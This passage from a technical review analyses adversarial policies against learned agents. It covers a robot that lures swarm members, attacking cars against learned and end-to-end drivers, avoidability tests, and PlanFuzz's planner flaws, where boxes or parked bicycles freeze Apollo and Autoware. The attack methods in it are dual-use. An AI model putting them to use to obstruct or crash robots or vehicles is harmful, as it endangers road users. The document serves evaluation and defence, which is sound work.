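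Even that margin does not isolate the effect of luring, because an adversary could also gain by slowing the gathering or by drawing the group towards one wall before fleeing to the other. The score also seems to cover more than the final positions. With nine robots in one corner and the tenth in the opposite corner, the distances would add up to only about 25 metres, roughly half the rivals' score. If the unit is metres, the score must include earlier parts of the trial, when all ten robots were still scattered.

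This could explain why the advantage was only 11%, even though luring one robot should raise the final total by 78%. But the advantage would also be small if the adversary had lured a robot in only a few of the ten trials. Li, Guo and colleagues report that only their attack lured a robot, and they show the result in a photograph, but they do not report how often it happened. A count of lured robots in each trial would be more informative than the score.

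In the arena, the adversary won over one of the other nine robots. The comparison covers only trained adversaries, so it doesn't show whether an untrained robot, such as one with a dead battery in the corner, would have attracted a neighbour too. The method takes its name from research in social psychology on how a persistent minority can win over a majority.

### What the attacker needed

The attack was black-box. The adversary trained in a simulator against the frozen victims, with access to the full state of the scene and the attack reward. It used the victims' actions to train its prediction model but did not need their reward. Once deployed, it acted only on its local observation, without the oracle.

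The "local" observations are not very restrictive in this task. A motion-capture system gave every robot, adversary and victims alike, its distance and direction to all the others, which is enough to work out where the whole group is. An adversary or victim that could detect only its nearest neighbours would have much less information.

The attacker also needs a place in the group. Li, Guo and colleagues suggest that it could join legitimately, as a car joins traffic, or hijack an existing member, such as one drone in a fleet. Joining may be easy in some systems. The survey of embodied AI by Li, Zheng and colleagues cites work that found a lack of authentication in methods for dividing tasks among robots.

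It is probably harder to obtain a realistic copy of the victims to train against. But hijacking a robot might solve both problems, because the robot has a policy stored on it. If the whole team runs the same network, as the simulated warehouse robots did, capturing one robot would give the attacker every robot's policy.

### From the simulator to the floor

The adversary trained only in simulation, so for the attack to work on the physical robots, both its movements and the victims' responses had to carry over. The victims used the same networks it had trained against, so any weakness in those networks was still present. But wheel slip and collisions between the robots could have kept the adversary from reaching the positions that triggered the weakness. The attack still scored best both in simulation and in the arena.

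The motion-capture system made this step easier because the robots did not have to locate one another with their own sensors. The trials therefore test whether the attack works with real motors and collisions, but give little evidence of whether it would work with poor perception. For attacks that work through appearance, perception is the difficulty. In *Beyond the Patch*, objects with textures designed in simulation still misled a camera-guided robot in the real world, but somewhat less effectively because of lighting, shadows and print quality.

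### A lost robot or a wrong meeting point

The lured robot ended up next to another robot, which is roughly what it had learned to do. In training, all ten robots normally converged on one place, so a rule such as "go to a nearby robot" could have worked almost as well as "go where everyone can meet". A robot that had learned the simpler rule would competently follow the adversary to the wrong meeting point. This would be goal misgeneralisation, as with the simulated agent that skilfully followed an anti-expert past every obstacle.

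The robot may instead have stopped acting competently. Once the team had learned to gather, it probably rarely saw a tight cluster with one robot moving away from it during training. The network's response to that situation could have been arbitrary, and the robot could have ended up near the adversary because the adversary drove to meet it. A photograph of the final positions fits both explanations, though competent pursuit seems the more natural one when a robot parks beside another.

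To help decide between them, the researchers could restart a trial just before the victim turns away, with the adversary in a different place each time. A victim that was pursuing the adversary competently would change course and reach it every time, instead of circling or driving to the same empty spot as before. Li, Guo and colleagues report no such test.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) reports signs of both kinds of failure in a later experiment on the same task, using teams trained with other algorithms. During training in simulation, the robots stayed put once they had gathered, and a team with no special protection learned to cluster tightly, then wait for stragglers. When one member was an adversary that never came, the others waited indefinitely. Their competence was intact, because they were following a rule that had worked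 throughout training. On physical robots, a team trained in the same way failed differently, with several robots malfunctioning and the group never gathering. That looks like lost competence, though some of it may be due to the hardware rather than the adversary. A failure in simulation is therefore an uncertain guide to what the physical robots will do.

### Physical tests since then

That experiment is also the closest to a repeat of the physical test. It used ten e-puck2 robots in an arena of the same size, with victims and adversaries trained in simulation. The researchers tested the unprotected team and four teams trained with earlier robustness methods. In those four, the adversary still misled one or more robots.

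A sixth team learned with the paper's own method, which penalises robots when their actions depend too heavily on what they have observed. Its members gathered without following the adversary and earned an average reward 14.29% higher than the best other team's.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* makes it more credible that one real robot can mislead others. It also suggests that the influence term is not always necessary, because its adversaries learned only to minimise the team's reward. Gleave and colleagues' method does the same, but it had not lured any robots in the first test. The victims' training differed between the two experiments, so some teams may be easier to mislead than others. Both experiments used the same robots and the same task, so the second adds little evidence about other robots or tasks.

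The journal version of the original paper, published in *Neural Networks* in November 2025, still describes the test as the first successful attack on real-world robot swarms. Physical tests of adversarial policies appear to have remained rare since then, and most related hardware work studies something different. *Keep on Going* (2025) uses a learned attacker only in training, to disturb a simulated humanoid, and then tests the hardened policy on a real Unitree G1 robot. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) reports attacks on real TurtleBot and Fetch robots, but these exploit a backdoor that a malicious simulator planted during training, whereas an adversarial policy has to find a weakness that is already there.

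*Task-Oriented Formation Decision via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer, because its robots steer others through their movement. Its learned policy herds a swarm of attackers, and the experiments include a trial with ten physical robots. However, the purpose is to control the attackers, not to search a finished policy for flaws.

Other researchers have put dishonest members into physical swarms. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026), the swarm checks the estimates each robot reports and removes suspected dishonest members, along with some honest robots. That check would not have caught the adversary in the gathering task, which reported no estimates and did its damage only by where it drove.

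## Cars whose driving makes a learned driver fail

The humanoid wrestlers had directly opposed goals, and the swarm robots shared a goal until one of them turned against the rest. Drivers' goals are partly opposed and partly shared, which makes traffic a general-sum game.

When an adversarial car rams a learned driver from the side, the crash may not reveal a fault in the driver, because even an excellent driver can't always escape a car that is trying to hit it. Such a crash is therefore weaker evidence than a trained wrestler's loss to a kneeling opponent, which does expose a fault in the wrestler. Gleave and colleagues knew of an earlier experiment with an adversarial car, but they studied only zero-sum contests because even the optimal driving policy may be exploitable.

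### When a crash shows a flaw

A crash or delay is evidence of a flaw only if a competent driver in the victim's place could have avoided it. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second takes 0.75 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. To stop, it needs

$$20 \times 0.75 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 7} = 15 + 28.6 \approx 44 \text{ metres}.$$

A learned driver can't avoid a collision by braking if another car swings into its lane and stops 30 metres ahead. If the car stops 60 metres ahead, braking can prevent the collision, so a learned driver that crashes anyway has a fault. At 50 metres, whether a crash counts as a fault depends on the standard used, since a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs 59 metres to stop.

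Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, turn this idea into a formal test. They keep the adversary's path $\mathcal{T}$ exactly as it was and replay the encounter with a different driver in the victim's car. If $C$ is 1 when the encounter ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, the crash counts against the tested driver when

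$$C(\text{tested driver}, \mathcal{T}) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad C(\text{competent driver}, \mathcal{T}) = 0.$$

The competent driver is a computer model of the "careful and competent" human driver that UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, uses as its standard. The model follows the victim's original route and controls only its own speed. It brakes after a set delay, and brakes harder as the danger grows. Exploitability makes a similar allowance by comparing a policy with the best one, but nobody knows the best driving policy, so this test uses a competent one instead.

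Xiao and colleagues applied it to four programs that generate dangerous traffic from recorded city drives. The table's last column gives the average share of time steps in which the adversary's acceleration, turning or jerk exceeded the researchers' limits for plausible motion.

| Program | Crashes a competent driver would have avoided | Implausible motion |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
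| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS (the researchers' own) | 88.7% | 0.04% |

More than nine in ten of STRIVE's crashes would also have happened to the competent driver, so the number of crashes is a poor measure of the driver under test.

CARS starts from a model of ordinary traffic and uses PPO to train one nearby vehicle to close in on the victim, a learned planner, and hit it. Three models of a competent driver all avoided the same 73.8% of these crashes, so about three quarters is a cautious estimate of the share that was avoidable. Two of the models put that share at 79.7% and 97.1%. The high avoidable share is good evidence that the planner mishandles some situations, though it doesn't measure how often the planner crashes.

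The reference driver can't steer, so the test misses crashes that a swerve would have prevented. This may partly explain why the share fell to 57.5% when the researchers moved the same adversary to roundabouts. The replay also assumes that the adversary would have driven the same path whatever the victim did. A real attacker could adjust and still hit a driver who braked early. A crash that passes the test therefore shows that the victim mishandled one path, but a better driver would not necessarily be safe from the attacker.

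### An adversarial car on a racetrack

The experiment that Gleave and colleagues knew of was by Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*. They trained an adversarial car in TORCS, a racing simulator, against two drivers, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other a conventional program that plans ahead with a model of the car's motion. At each step the adversary lost points equal to its distance from the target car, and it earned 200 points if the two cars were colliding.

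The learned driver was harder to hit than the conventional one. The adversary needed about 890 training episodes against the learned driver and 470 against the conventional driver. Once trained, it took an average of 51 seconds to hit the learned driver and 22 seconds to hit the conventional one.

These times don't show a flaw in either driver, because Behzadan and Munir did not check whether a competent driver would have escaped. A fast car may also last longer just because it is harder to catch. The adversary's best returns were 15,400 against the learned driver and 13,900 against the conventional one. Each step could earn at most 200 points, so the adversary must have spent at least 77 steps in contact with the learned driver and 70 with the conventional one, which looks more like repeated ramming than provoking a mistake.

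Behzadan and Munir also proposed rewarding the adversary for making its target hit something else, or for pushing it off its route, but they didn't test either idea. Success at those tasks would reveal more about the target's driving, because a collision with the adversary itself wouldn't count.

### Bystanders that learn to interfere

The adversaries in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* are other vehicles on the same road that take no part in the victims' task, either as rivals or as partners. During training, they see only part of the scene and find out at the end of each episode whether the victims succeeded. They have no access to the victims' rewards or networks.

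An adversary with so little information needs a reward based on what an outsider can observe. The researchers chose two signs that a victim is failing, damage to its vehicle and delay to its task, and added them up with weights set by hand:

$$R_\alpha = w_1 R_{\text{damage}} + w_2 R_{\text{delay}}.$$

Calculating this at every step would still require a view of the whole road. The researchers therefore trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, to estimate the reward from the adversaries' partial observations. If $\hat{r}_t$ is its estimate at step $t$, training minimises

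$$\left(R_{\text{end}} - \sum_t \hat{r}_t\right)^2,$$

where $R_{\text{end}}$ is zero if the victims completed their task and a large positive number if they failed.

The network's estimates for the individual steps only have to add up to $R_{\text{end}}$. Suppose $R_{\text{end}}$ is 10 for a failed episode of 40 steps. The network could assign 0.25 to every step or all 10 to a single step, and that episode alone would not favour either. Over many episodes, it fits the totals best by giving credit to moments whose observations predict failure, such as a victim braking hard nearby, though the adversary may have done nothing to cause that failure. But if the adversaries learn to seek out moments that earn credit without leading to failures, the totals become too high and further training lowers the estimates.

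The researchers tested the method in the computer game StarCraft II and in Highway-env, a simple driving simulator. The driving results were as follows.

| Scenario | Victims | Adversaries | Other vehicles | Success without attack | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 3 | 3 | 2 | 100% | 12% |
| Intersection | 1 | 3 | 2 | 72% | 28% |

The paper's introduction gives these reductions as 80% and 40%, but the measured success rates fell by 88 and 44 percentage points. A separate comparison gives 90% and 45%, which match the measured falls after rounding. In that comparison, adversaries trained with an older type of reward, like the one Gleave and colleagues used, reduced success rates by only 25% on the highway and 30% at the intersection. The new reward therefore made a large difference on the highway and a modest one at the intersection. The paper gives no margins of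 error for these figures.

The two scenarios also differ in the number of victims. At the intersection, three adversaries faced one victim, while the highway had three victims. If success on the highway required all three to finish, the 12% success rate would be less dramatic than it looks, because three cars that each finished 49% of the time, independently of one another, would all finish in 12% of episodes.

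None of this passes the avoidability test, because the researchers did not put a competent driver in the victim's place. Three vehicles can box in a fourth so that no driver could get through. The adversaries were neutral only in that they had no part in the task, and nothing in their reward discouraged them from blocking or hitting a victim. It would also help to know how the victims fared alongside three extra vehicles that drove aimlessly. The researchers raise a similar objection to the attack on the robot swarm, whose victims might have failed because they had lost an ally. In their experiments, a single team member acting at random could greatly increase the failure rate.

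Highway-env leaves out cameras and other sensors, and simplifies how vehicles move and how background traffic behaves. This makes it useful for studying decisions separately from perception, but the failure rates measured in it are a poor guide to how often real cars would fail.

The paper concludes that existing defences don't stop the attack, but the researchers tested only one defence in traffic, at one intersection. That defence, CAMP, is a training method designed to withstand noisy observations. It raised success under attack from 28% to 44% and success without an attack from 72% to 82%, so the attack lowered success by 38 points instead of 44. The researchers tried two other defences only in StarCraft, and neither solved the problem. One was retraining the victims against the adversaries. The other, PATROL, kept success at 82% against one adversary, but only at 38% after the researchers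 retrained the attack and changed the number of adversaries.

### An attacker that stays out of the crash

Rewarding an attacking car for contact encourages ramming, but a person inside that car would want to avoid a crash. *D4+* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the attacking car to make other cars collide with one another without being hit itself. The outcome then depends much more on how the other cars respond.

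The experiment runs in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, on a straight road where traffic is too heavy to change lanes. The attacker leads a line of four cars. The researchers describe the simulated cars as digital twins of self-driving vehicles, but the three followers use a generic, hand-written form of adaptive cruise control, not a learned policy. D4+ therefore shows how to search for harmful driving but provides no direct evidence about learned drivers.

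When a follower is close to the car ahead, its controller sets the acceleration to

$$a = K_p\,(g - d) + K_v\,(v_{\text{ahead}} - v),$$

where $g$ is the gap, $d$ is the gap it tries to keep, $v$ is its speed and $v_{\text{ahead}}$ is the speed of the car in front. The constants $K_p$ and $K_v$ set how strongly it reacts.

The attacker can only speed up and slow down. The search program picks a throttle or brake setting for every sixth second and fills in a smooth curve between them. After each simulation it calculates a score, which in simplified notation is

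$$\rho = \min\left(\min_t\,[\,g_0(t) - s\,],\ \max_{i,\,t}\,[\,s - g_i(t)\,]\right).$$

Here $g_0$ is the gap behind the attacker, each $g_i$ is a gap between two followers, and any gap smaller than $s$ counts as a crash. The score is positive only if the attacker avoids a crash and at least two followers collide. If the attacker always has three metres to spare and the closest followers are one metre short of a crash, the score is $-1$, which the program can use to identify the attempt as a near miss.

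Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the next attempt. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of how the score depends on the settings and tries the most promising ones. The cross-entropy method draws settings at random from a probability distribution, then shifts the distribution towards the ones that scored best. Each method had 100 simulations for every combination of speed and following distance. The table gives the number of successful attacks.

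| Start of the attack | Bayesian optimisation | Cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|
| With all the cars at rest | 1,594 | 369 |
| With the cars at a steady speed | 1,840 | 869 |

The tests covered three speeds, from 20 to 30 metres per second, and following distances from 3 to 15 metres. If the researchers tried every whole metre, each number in the table is out of 3,900, and the more effective search succeeded up to 47% of the time. That rate measures the search rather than the danger on a road, because Bayesian optimisation tends to try close variations of a pattern once it has found one that works. When the researchers grouped the successful attacks for particular speeds and distances, they found only two or three types, which generally alternated between speeding up and braking.

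The free patterns worked most often when the followers tried to keep 7 to 9 metres apart. In tests with simpler, preset patterns, the car behind usually hit the attacker when the set distance was below 5 metres, which counted as a failed attack. Attacks were least successful at about 11 metres or more, though higher speeds let some succeed at longer distances. Most of the recorded collisions with preset patterns were mild, with average speed differences between 6 and 9 kilometres per hour, but the worst reached 25.

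Applying the avoidability test here depends on when the competent driver takes over. At 25 metres per second, a car 7 metres behind another covers the gap in

$$\frac{7}{25} = 0.28 \text{ seconds}.$$

If both cars brake equally hard, the one behind must start braking within that time to avoid a collision, which a human driver could not reliably do. A competent driver who took over just as the car ahead braked would therefore probably crash too, but one in control from the start would have kept farther back. The flaw is mainly in the set following distance, and Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues recommend making it longer or varying it with speed.

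Human drivers respond differently to the same manoeuvre, so someone who uses it to try to cause a crash may well end up in the crash themselves. Cars that run the same software, however, are likely to share its weaknesses, just as warehouse robots that share a network are.

### Networks that drive from camera images

Many recent driving policies are end-to-end, meaning that one network turns camera images into a planned path. Testing them against an adversarial car is harder than testing a planner that receives exact positions, because the adversary has to look realistic in every camera image.

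Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, used an image generator in adversarial tests of two end-to-end driving networks, UniAD and VAD. In each test, the network first drove through a recording of real traffic while the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. A traffic model then proposed 32 plausible paths for one of those vehicles. The program chose a smooth, likely path that would cause an early collision if the network repeated the route it had just driven, then ran the test again with the vehicle on that path.

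Across 500 pieces of traffic, UniAD's completion rate fell from 87% to 40% when the adversary was present, and VAD's fell from 81% to 41%. These tests were closed-loop, meaning the car followed the network's plans and the images changed accordingly. But Geng and colleagues did not check whether anyone could have avoided the collisions. UniAD also detected objects less well in the generated images, scoring 18.5 compared with 37.9 on the original photographs. The image generator was the same with and without the adversary, so poor images can't explain the whole fall, but they may still have made it harder to detect a car that the network had to avoid quickly.

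Newer methods try to create traffic in which the tested car can avoid crashing. *SaFeR* (2026) limits its adversaries to situations that the tested car could in theory survive. *RiskStage* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) inserts an adversarial car into reconstructions of real drives. It keeps the result only if a car repeating the original drive crashes but could have avoided the crash by some combination of braking, accelerating and moving sideways, without leaving the road or hitting anyone else.

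UniAD, VAD and a third network, DiffusionDrive, were adapted to the reconstructed images before testing. Between 19.1% and 21.4% of the networks' three-second plans led to a collision, compared with 1.7% to 2.2% in the original scenes. The test set included 119 scenes with an adversary and 31 ordinary ones, so the collision rate with an adversary present was probably a little higher.

The existence of an escape route doesn't show that a competent driver would have taken it. The program that looks for an escape has the adversary's entire future path, which a driver must guess, so a careful human might also have crashed in some of these scenes. Implausible motion is a smaller concern here than in some earlier work. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) notes that scenes from a program called Challenger raised collision rates by up to 26 times.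 But 41.9% of Challenger's adversarial cars exceeded an acceleration limit that Xie and colleagues took from tyre tests, compared with 3.3% of their own.

Xie and colleagues measured these collision rates in open-loop tests. The network produced a plan and the program checked it for collisions, but no car drove it, so the network could not correct it a moment later. Open-loop results can differ greatly from closed-loop ones. In *CriticalScenes* (2026), extra training on dangerous scenes reduced UniAD's open-loop collision rate on such scenes from 9.6% to 3.6%, but its collision rate in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark, fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%.

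Collision rates from different set-ups can't simply be compared, even when the tests are closed-loop. In NeuroNCAP, a car meets oncoming, crossing or stationary vehicles in reconstructions of real streets. *CriticalScenes* reports that a network called SparseDrive crashed in 52.7% of these tests before any extra training, while *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* gives 28.0% for a network of the same name.

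Comparing two drivers in the same set-up can help show whether collisions were avoidable. In *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), a network called TransFuser++ hit an adversary vehicle in 48 of 160 simulations, while a newer one, TFv6, did so in 8. If both faced the same 160 situations, TFv6 avoided the adversary in at least 40 of the 48 in which TransFuser++ hit it. This comparison judges the older network against a real competitor instead of an idealised human. It is rough, because TFv6 may drive at a different speed and reach the junction when the adversary is no longer in the way, but it suggests that most of the older network's collisions were avoidable.

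### Failing to react at all

A learned driver that has an avoidable crash with an adversarial car may simply be bad at responding to objects in its path, so the crash doesn't show that the adversary found anything subtle.

*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six current driving models: four vision-language-action models and two world-action models, which adapt a network trained to generate video. The researchers added a pedestrian or a stationary car to real driving scenes, at a point that the model's car would reach in half a second to two seconds. Only the added object and its shadow differed from the original images, so any change in the planned path had to come from the object.

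The plans hardly changed for four of the models. Adding a pedestrian raised their share of safe plans by at most about two percentage points, and usually by less than one. The two strongest models, both from a family called Alpamayo, did much better when they had more time, but even in the best case, with a standing pedestrian two seconds away, 62% of plans were unsafe. The objects were easy to recognise, since an ordinary detection program found 99.3% of them. Most of the collisions were also avoidable, and leaving out cases in which even hard braking would have failed barely changed the improvement.

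This comparison resembles the test with the masked humanoid, but there the runner failed because it could see the adversary. Most of these driving models would have planned almost the same path with or without the object. They fail to use what they observe, and an adversary can exploit this just by being in the way. With pedestrians, the Alpamayo models' written reasoning often mentioned the hazard, but the planned path mostly did not properly account for it.

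These were open-loop tests at 40 kilometres per hour or less, with objects much closer than most drivers ever encounter. They don't explain every failure with an adversarial car, but they suggest replacing the adversary with an ordinary vehicle that reaches the same place at the same time, a control not reported for any of the tests of end-to-end networks described here. If the network hits the ordinary vehicle just as often, the adversary's particular way of driving there had nothing to do with the crash. If the network avoids it but hits the adversary, the adversary has probably found a weakness like the runner's.

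## Making a cautious vehicle stop

A self-driving car has to react to objects in its path to be safe, but if it reacts too readily, it is easy to obstruct. Someone can stop it without confusing it, by arranging harmless things around it that trigger one of the cautious rules in its software. The car then stops as it was designed to, like a factory robot making a protective stop, even though nothing is in its way.

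*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes PlanFuzz, a program that searches for such rules so that developers can correct them. It tests the planner, the part of the driving software that decides whether to carry on, stop or change lanes. PlanFuzz adds boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians and other vehicles to a simulated scene and gives the planner their exact positions and sizes, so camera errors can't cause a bad decision.

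### Two boxes beside an empty lane

One of the planners came from Apollo 5.0, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Before following a lane, it checks that the lane is wide enough. It keeps 0.4 metres clear of every stationary object, including objects outside the lane. If someone puts a box just beyond each edge of a narrow urban lane, 2.7 metres wide, the planner calculates a usable width of

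$$2.7 - 2 \times 0.4 = 1.9 \text{ metres}.$$

The car is 2.11 metres wide by default, so the planner treats the empty lane as blocked. On a single-lane road the car stops and never starts again. The trick still works when one box is up to five metres farther along the road than the other.

Autoware, another open-source system, keeps 1.2 metres clear, so the boxes can stand more than 80 centimetres outside a lane of the same width. In a simulation with the complete Autoware software, the car stopped about ten metres before the boxes and was still there half an hour later. Wan and colleagues also drove a real car between a cardboard box and a bin in a car park and fed its laser-scanner data to Autoware. The planner returned a decision to stop in every frame. Because a person was driving for safety, the test confirms the planner's decision but not the whole attack.

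### Recognising an unnecessary stop

A collision is easy for a testing program to detect. An unnecessary stop is harder, because stopping is often right, and any car should stop for a box in the middle of its lane. Wan and colleagues therefore wrote rules, called planning invariants, for situations in which driving on is clearly acceptable. If $O$ is the set of objects near the car, the rule for following a lane is

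$$\text{every } x \in O \text{ is harmless} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the car does not stop}.$$

A stationary object is harmless if it is entirely outside the lanes the car plans to use. A vehicle is harmless if it is following the car, or driving elsewhere with no sign of moving into the car's path. A pedestrian is harmless if they are off the road and not heading for the car's lanes. A planner breaks the rule if it stops when all the objects are harmless.

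PlanFuzz's rule resembles the test that counts a crash against a learned driver only if a competent driver would have avoided it. Both exclude failures that the attacker could have forced on anyone. The rule is strict, so PlanFuzz misses some needless stops. For example, a box that projects two centimetres into a wide lane doesn't count as harmless, though most drivers would pass it without slowing down.

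### Measuring how close the planner is to stopping

PlanFuzz starts with randomly placed objects and moves any that break the rule to the nearest permitted position. Like other genetic algorithms, it then alters the objects, swaps them between scenes, and keeps the most promising scenes.

It needs more than the planner's final decision to tell which scenes are promising. The table shows what happens when one box stands right beside the left edge of the 2.7-metre lane and the other moves towards the right edge.

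| Distance of the second box from the lane | Usable width | Width to spare | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 m | 2.25 m | 0.14 m | Drive on |
| 0.25 m | 2.15 m | 0.04 m | Drive on |
| 0.20 m | 2.10 m | −0.01 m | Stop |

The width to spare gives the search a direction, which the decision can't do because it is the same in the first two rows. PlanFuzz reads such numbers from inside the running program. It adds up the numerical gaps in the comparisons that lead to a stop, then adds a measure of how many branches of the code still separate the planner from stopping. Wan and colleagues call the total the vulnerability distance, and the search tries to reduce it. Unlike the adversaries that faced the humanoids, PlanFuzz therefore needs the victim's source code, which a developer has and an outside attacker usually doesn't.

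With this measure, PlanFuzz found a flaw in 46 seconds on average. Random sampling within the same rules took 208 seconds, and a general-purpose testing program found none in 24 hours. The comparison slightly favors PlanFuzz because the researchers began each test from a recorded scene in which it had already succeeded.

### Nine flaws in three planners

Wan and colleagues tested two very different versions of Apollo's planner and one version of Autoware's. They found nine previously unreported flaws.

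| What the car is doing | What triggers the flaw | Planner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Objects just off the road | Apollo | Permanent stop |
| Changing lanes | A car following closely | Apollo | No lane change |
| Passing a blockage in the opposite lane | Something parked beyond the blockage | Apollo | Permanent stop |
| Passing a blockage in the opposite lane | A box off the road | Apollo | Permanent stop |
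| Crossing at traffic lights | A pedestrian standing off the road | Apollo | Permanent stop |
| Crossing at traffic lights | A pedestrian leaving the junction | Apollo | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Waiting at a stop sign | Parked bicycles off the road | Apollo | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Objects off the road | Autoware | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Vehicles moving in other lanes | Autoware | Emergency stop |

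The bicycle flaw comes from how Apollo applies the custom that the first to arrive at a four-way stop goes first. Apollo lists the vehicles and bicycles that were there before it and waits for them to leave. The list includes any bicycle within five metres of the centre of a lane, even one parked beside the road, so Apollo can end up waiting for a bicycle that never leaves. Apollo has time limits meant to end such waits, but two parked bicycles are enough to make them fail.

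The lane-changing flaw needs a moving attacker. Apollo refuses to change lanes if a nearby vehicle comes within 2.5 metres of the centre of the lane it wants to enter. A car 2.11 metres wide, driving in the middle of the next lane, has its side

$$3.55 - \frac{2.11}{2} \approx 2.495 \text{ metres}$$

from that centre if the lanes are 3.55 metres wide. Someone who simply follows the victim closely can therefore keep it from changing lanes and make it miss its turning, again and again.

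Only one of the nine flaws, involving a box off the road beside a blockage, looks like a programming mistake. The other eight come from overly cautious settings or rules.

All three planners were conventional programs, not learned policies, so the study provides no direct evidence about neural networks. A learned driver could acquire similar habits from a heavy penalty for collisions or from copying very careful drivers. The rule for recognising a needless stop would work for it too, because the rule uses only the scene and the driver's decision. The measure that guides the search would have to change, because a network has no comparisons written in code to trace. Wan and colleagues suggest using the network's gradient, which shows how small changes in its inputs affect its output.

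Lim and Soh's loading robot also stopped because of a harmless bystander. Its designers had penalised every wasted step, so the freeze was a failure of training, whereas Apollo's car stopped because of caution its designers intended.

### The trade-off between collisions and obstruction

Suppose a car estimates a probability $p$ that driving on will cause a collision. A collision costs $C$, and a needless stop costs $D$. The average cost of driving on is $pC$, and the average cost of stopping is $(1-p)D$, so the car should stop when

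$$p > \frac{D}{C + D}.$$

If a collision is 10,000 times as costly as a needless stop, this threshold is about 0.01%.

If one in 2,000 people (0.05%) who stand at a certain spot on the kerb steps out without looking, the car should stop for anyone who stands there. This is a good policy for ordinary pedestrians, because the average loss from driving on is five times the loss from stopping. But someone who doesn't intend to step out can stand there all day and stop every car. This person looks the same as everyone else, so the car uses an estimate that is correct for people in general but too high in this case.

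Raising the threshold above 0.05% would prevent the obstruction, but the car would then hit the one ordinary pedestrian in 2,000 who steps out. Lowering it would protect people in places that look even safer, but would also give an obstructor more places to stand.

The same choice arises with Apollo's boxes. To get through a 2.7-metre lane with a box at each edge, a car 2.11 metres wide can keep no more than

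$$\frac{2.7 - 2.11}{2} = 0.295 \text{ metres}$$

clear on each side. That may be enough at walking pace and too little at 50 kilometres per hour. Wan and colleagues suggest making the margin depend on speed, so that a car could creep past the boxes instead of choosing between full speed and a permanent stop. They leave the design to later work, since the right margin also depends on the road and the vehicle.

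Stopping can cause collisions as well as prevent them. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, reports that a human driver rear-ended a robotaxi that, according to its operator Waymo, was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the human driver for following too closely. Nobody had set out to make the robotaxi stop, but an attacker who provoked sudden stops on a fast road could expect to cause some similar collisions.

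### Whether people will take advantage of cars that yield

If a car always gives way, people have little reason to give way to it. Most people don't step in front of a human driver because the driver may be distracted or stubborn, but a car that is certain to stop removes that risk. Once people learn this, pedestrians can cross whenever they like and drivers can push in at junctions. The car's delays then grow, even though its policy hasn't changed and each stop is correct. In effect, the public would learn an adversarial policy by trial and error, though most people would only want to save time.

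Some evidence supports this. Wan and colleagues cite reports from 2016 to 2019 that human drivers had "bullied" self-driving cars from Waymo, Uber and Volvo. Waymo's cars had trouble pulling away from stop signs because passing drivers took advantage of their caution. Huck and colleagues' simulated worker found a similar tactic, repeatedly stepping in front of the delivery robot to make it stop. But the reports from the road are anecdotes and don't establish that people pushed in more as they got to know the cars.

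The argument also assumes that the cars always yield, but robotaxis in 2026 did not, so a pedestrian who counted on one to stop was taking a risk. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), federal investigators were asking whether a software update had failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after the update. A Waymo car had also struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January.

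Pedestrians have not brought the service to a standstill either. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that Waymo's cars were covering another four million miles a week by December. This counts against the strongest version of the argument, but a few extra seconds at each crossing would not show up in the mileage. Filming the same crossings for a year or two would be a better test. The argument would be right if people increasingly stepped out in front of robotaxis but not in front of human drivers.

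### The traffic break of 6 November

On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol held back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco while it cleared debris from the road. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in such a traffic break, patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across the lanes so that nobody can pass. A driverless Waymo came up to the queue, edged towards a gap near the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved into the gap, and the Waymo eventually returned to the queue. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the Highway Patrol had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

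The officers were acting lawfully and none of them was trying to make the Waymo fail, but they were doing something cars rarely encounter, and it led the Waymo to do the wrong thing. A competent driver would probably have done better. Hogan found the first traffic break confusing too, but slowed down and stayed behind the police.

The reports do not explain why the car tried to pass, so the incident can't be counted as a failure of a learned policy. Passing slow or stationary vehicles is usually right, and the software may have done so here when it shouldn't have. The car was not cautious enough, whereas PlanFuzz looks for excessive caution.

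Regulators acted within a week, though mainly because Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three had entered a construction closure on Route 101 the day before the traffic break. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from all state freeways. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that this was the second time in 2026 that the company had halted freeway rides in California.

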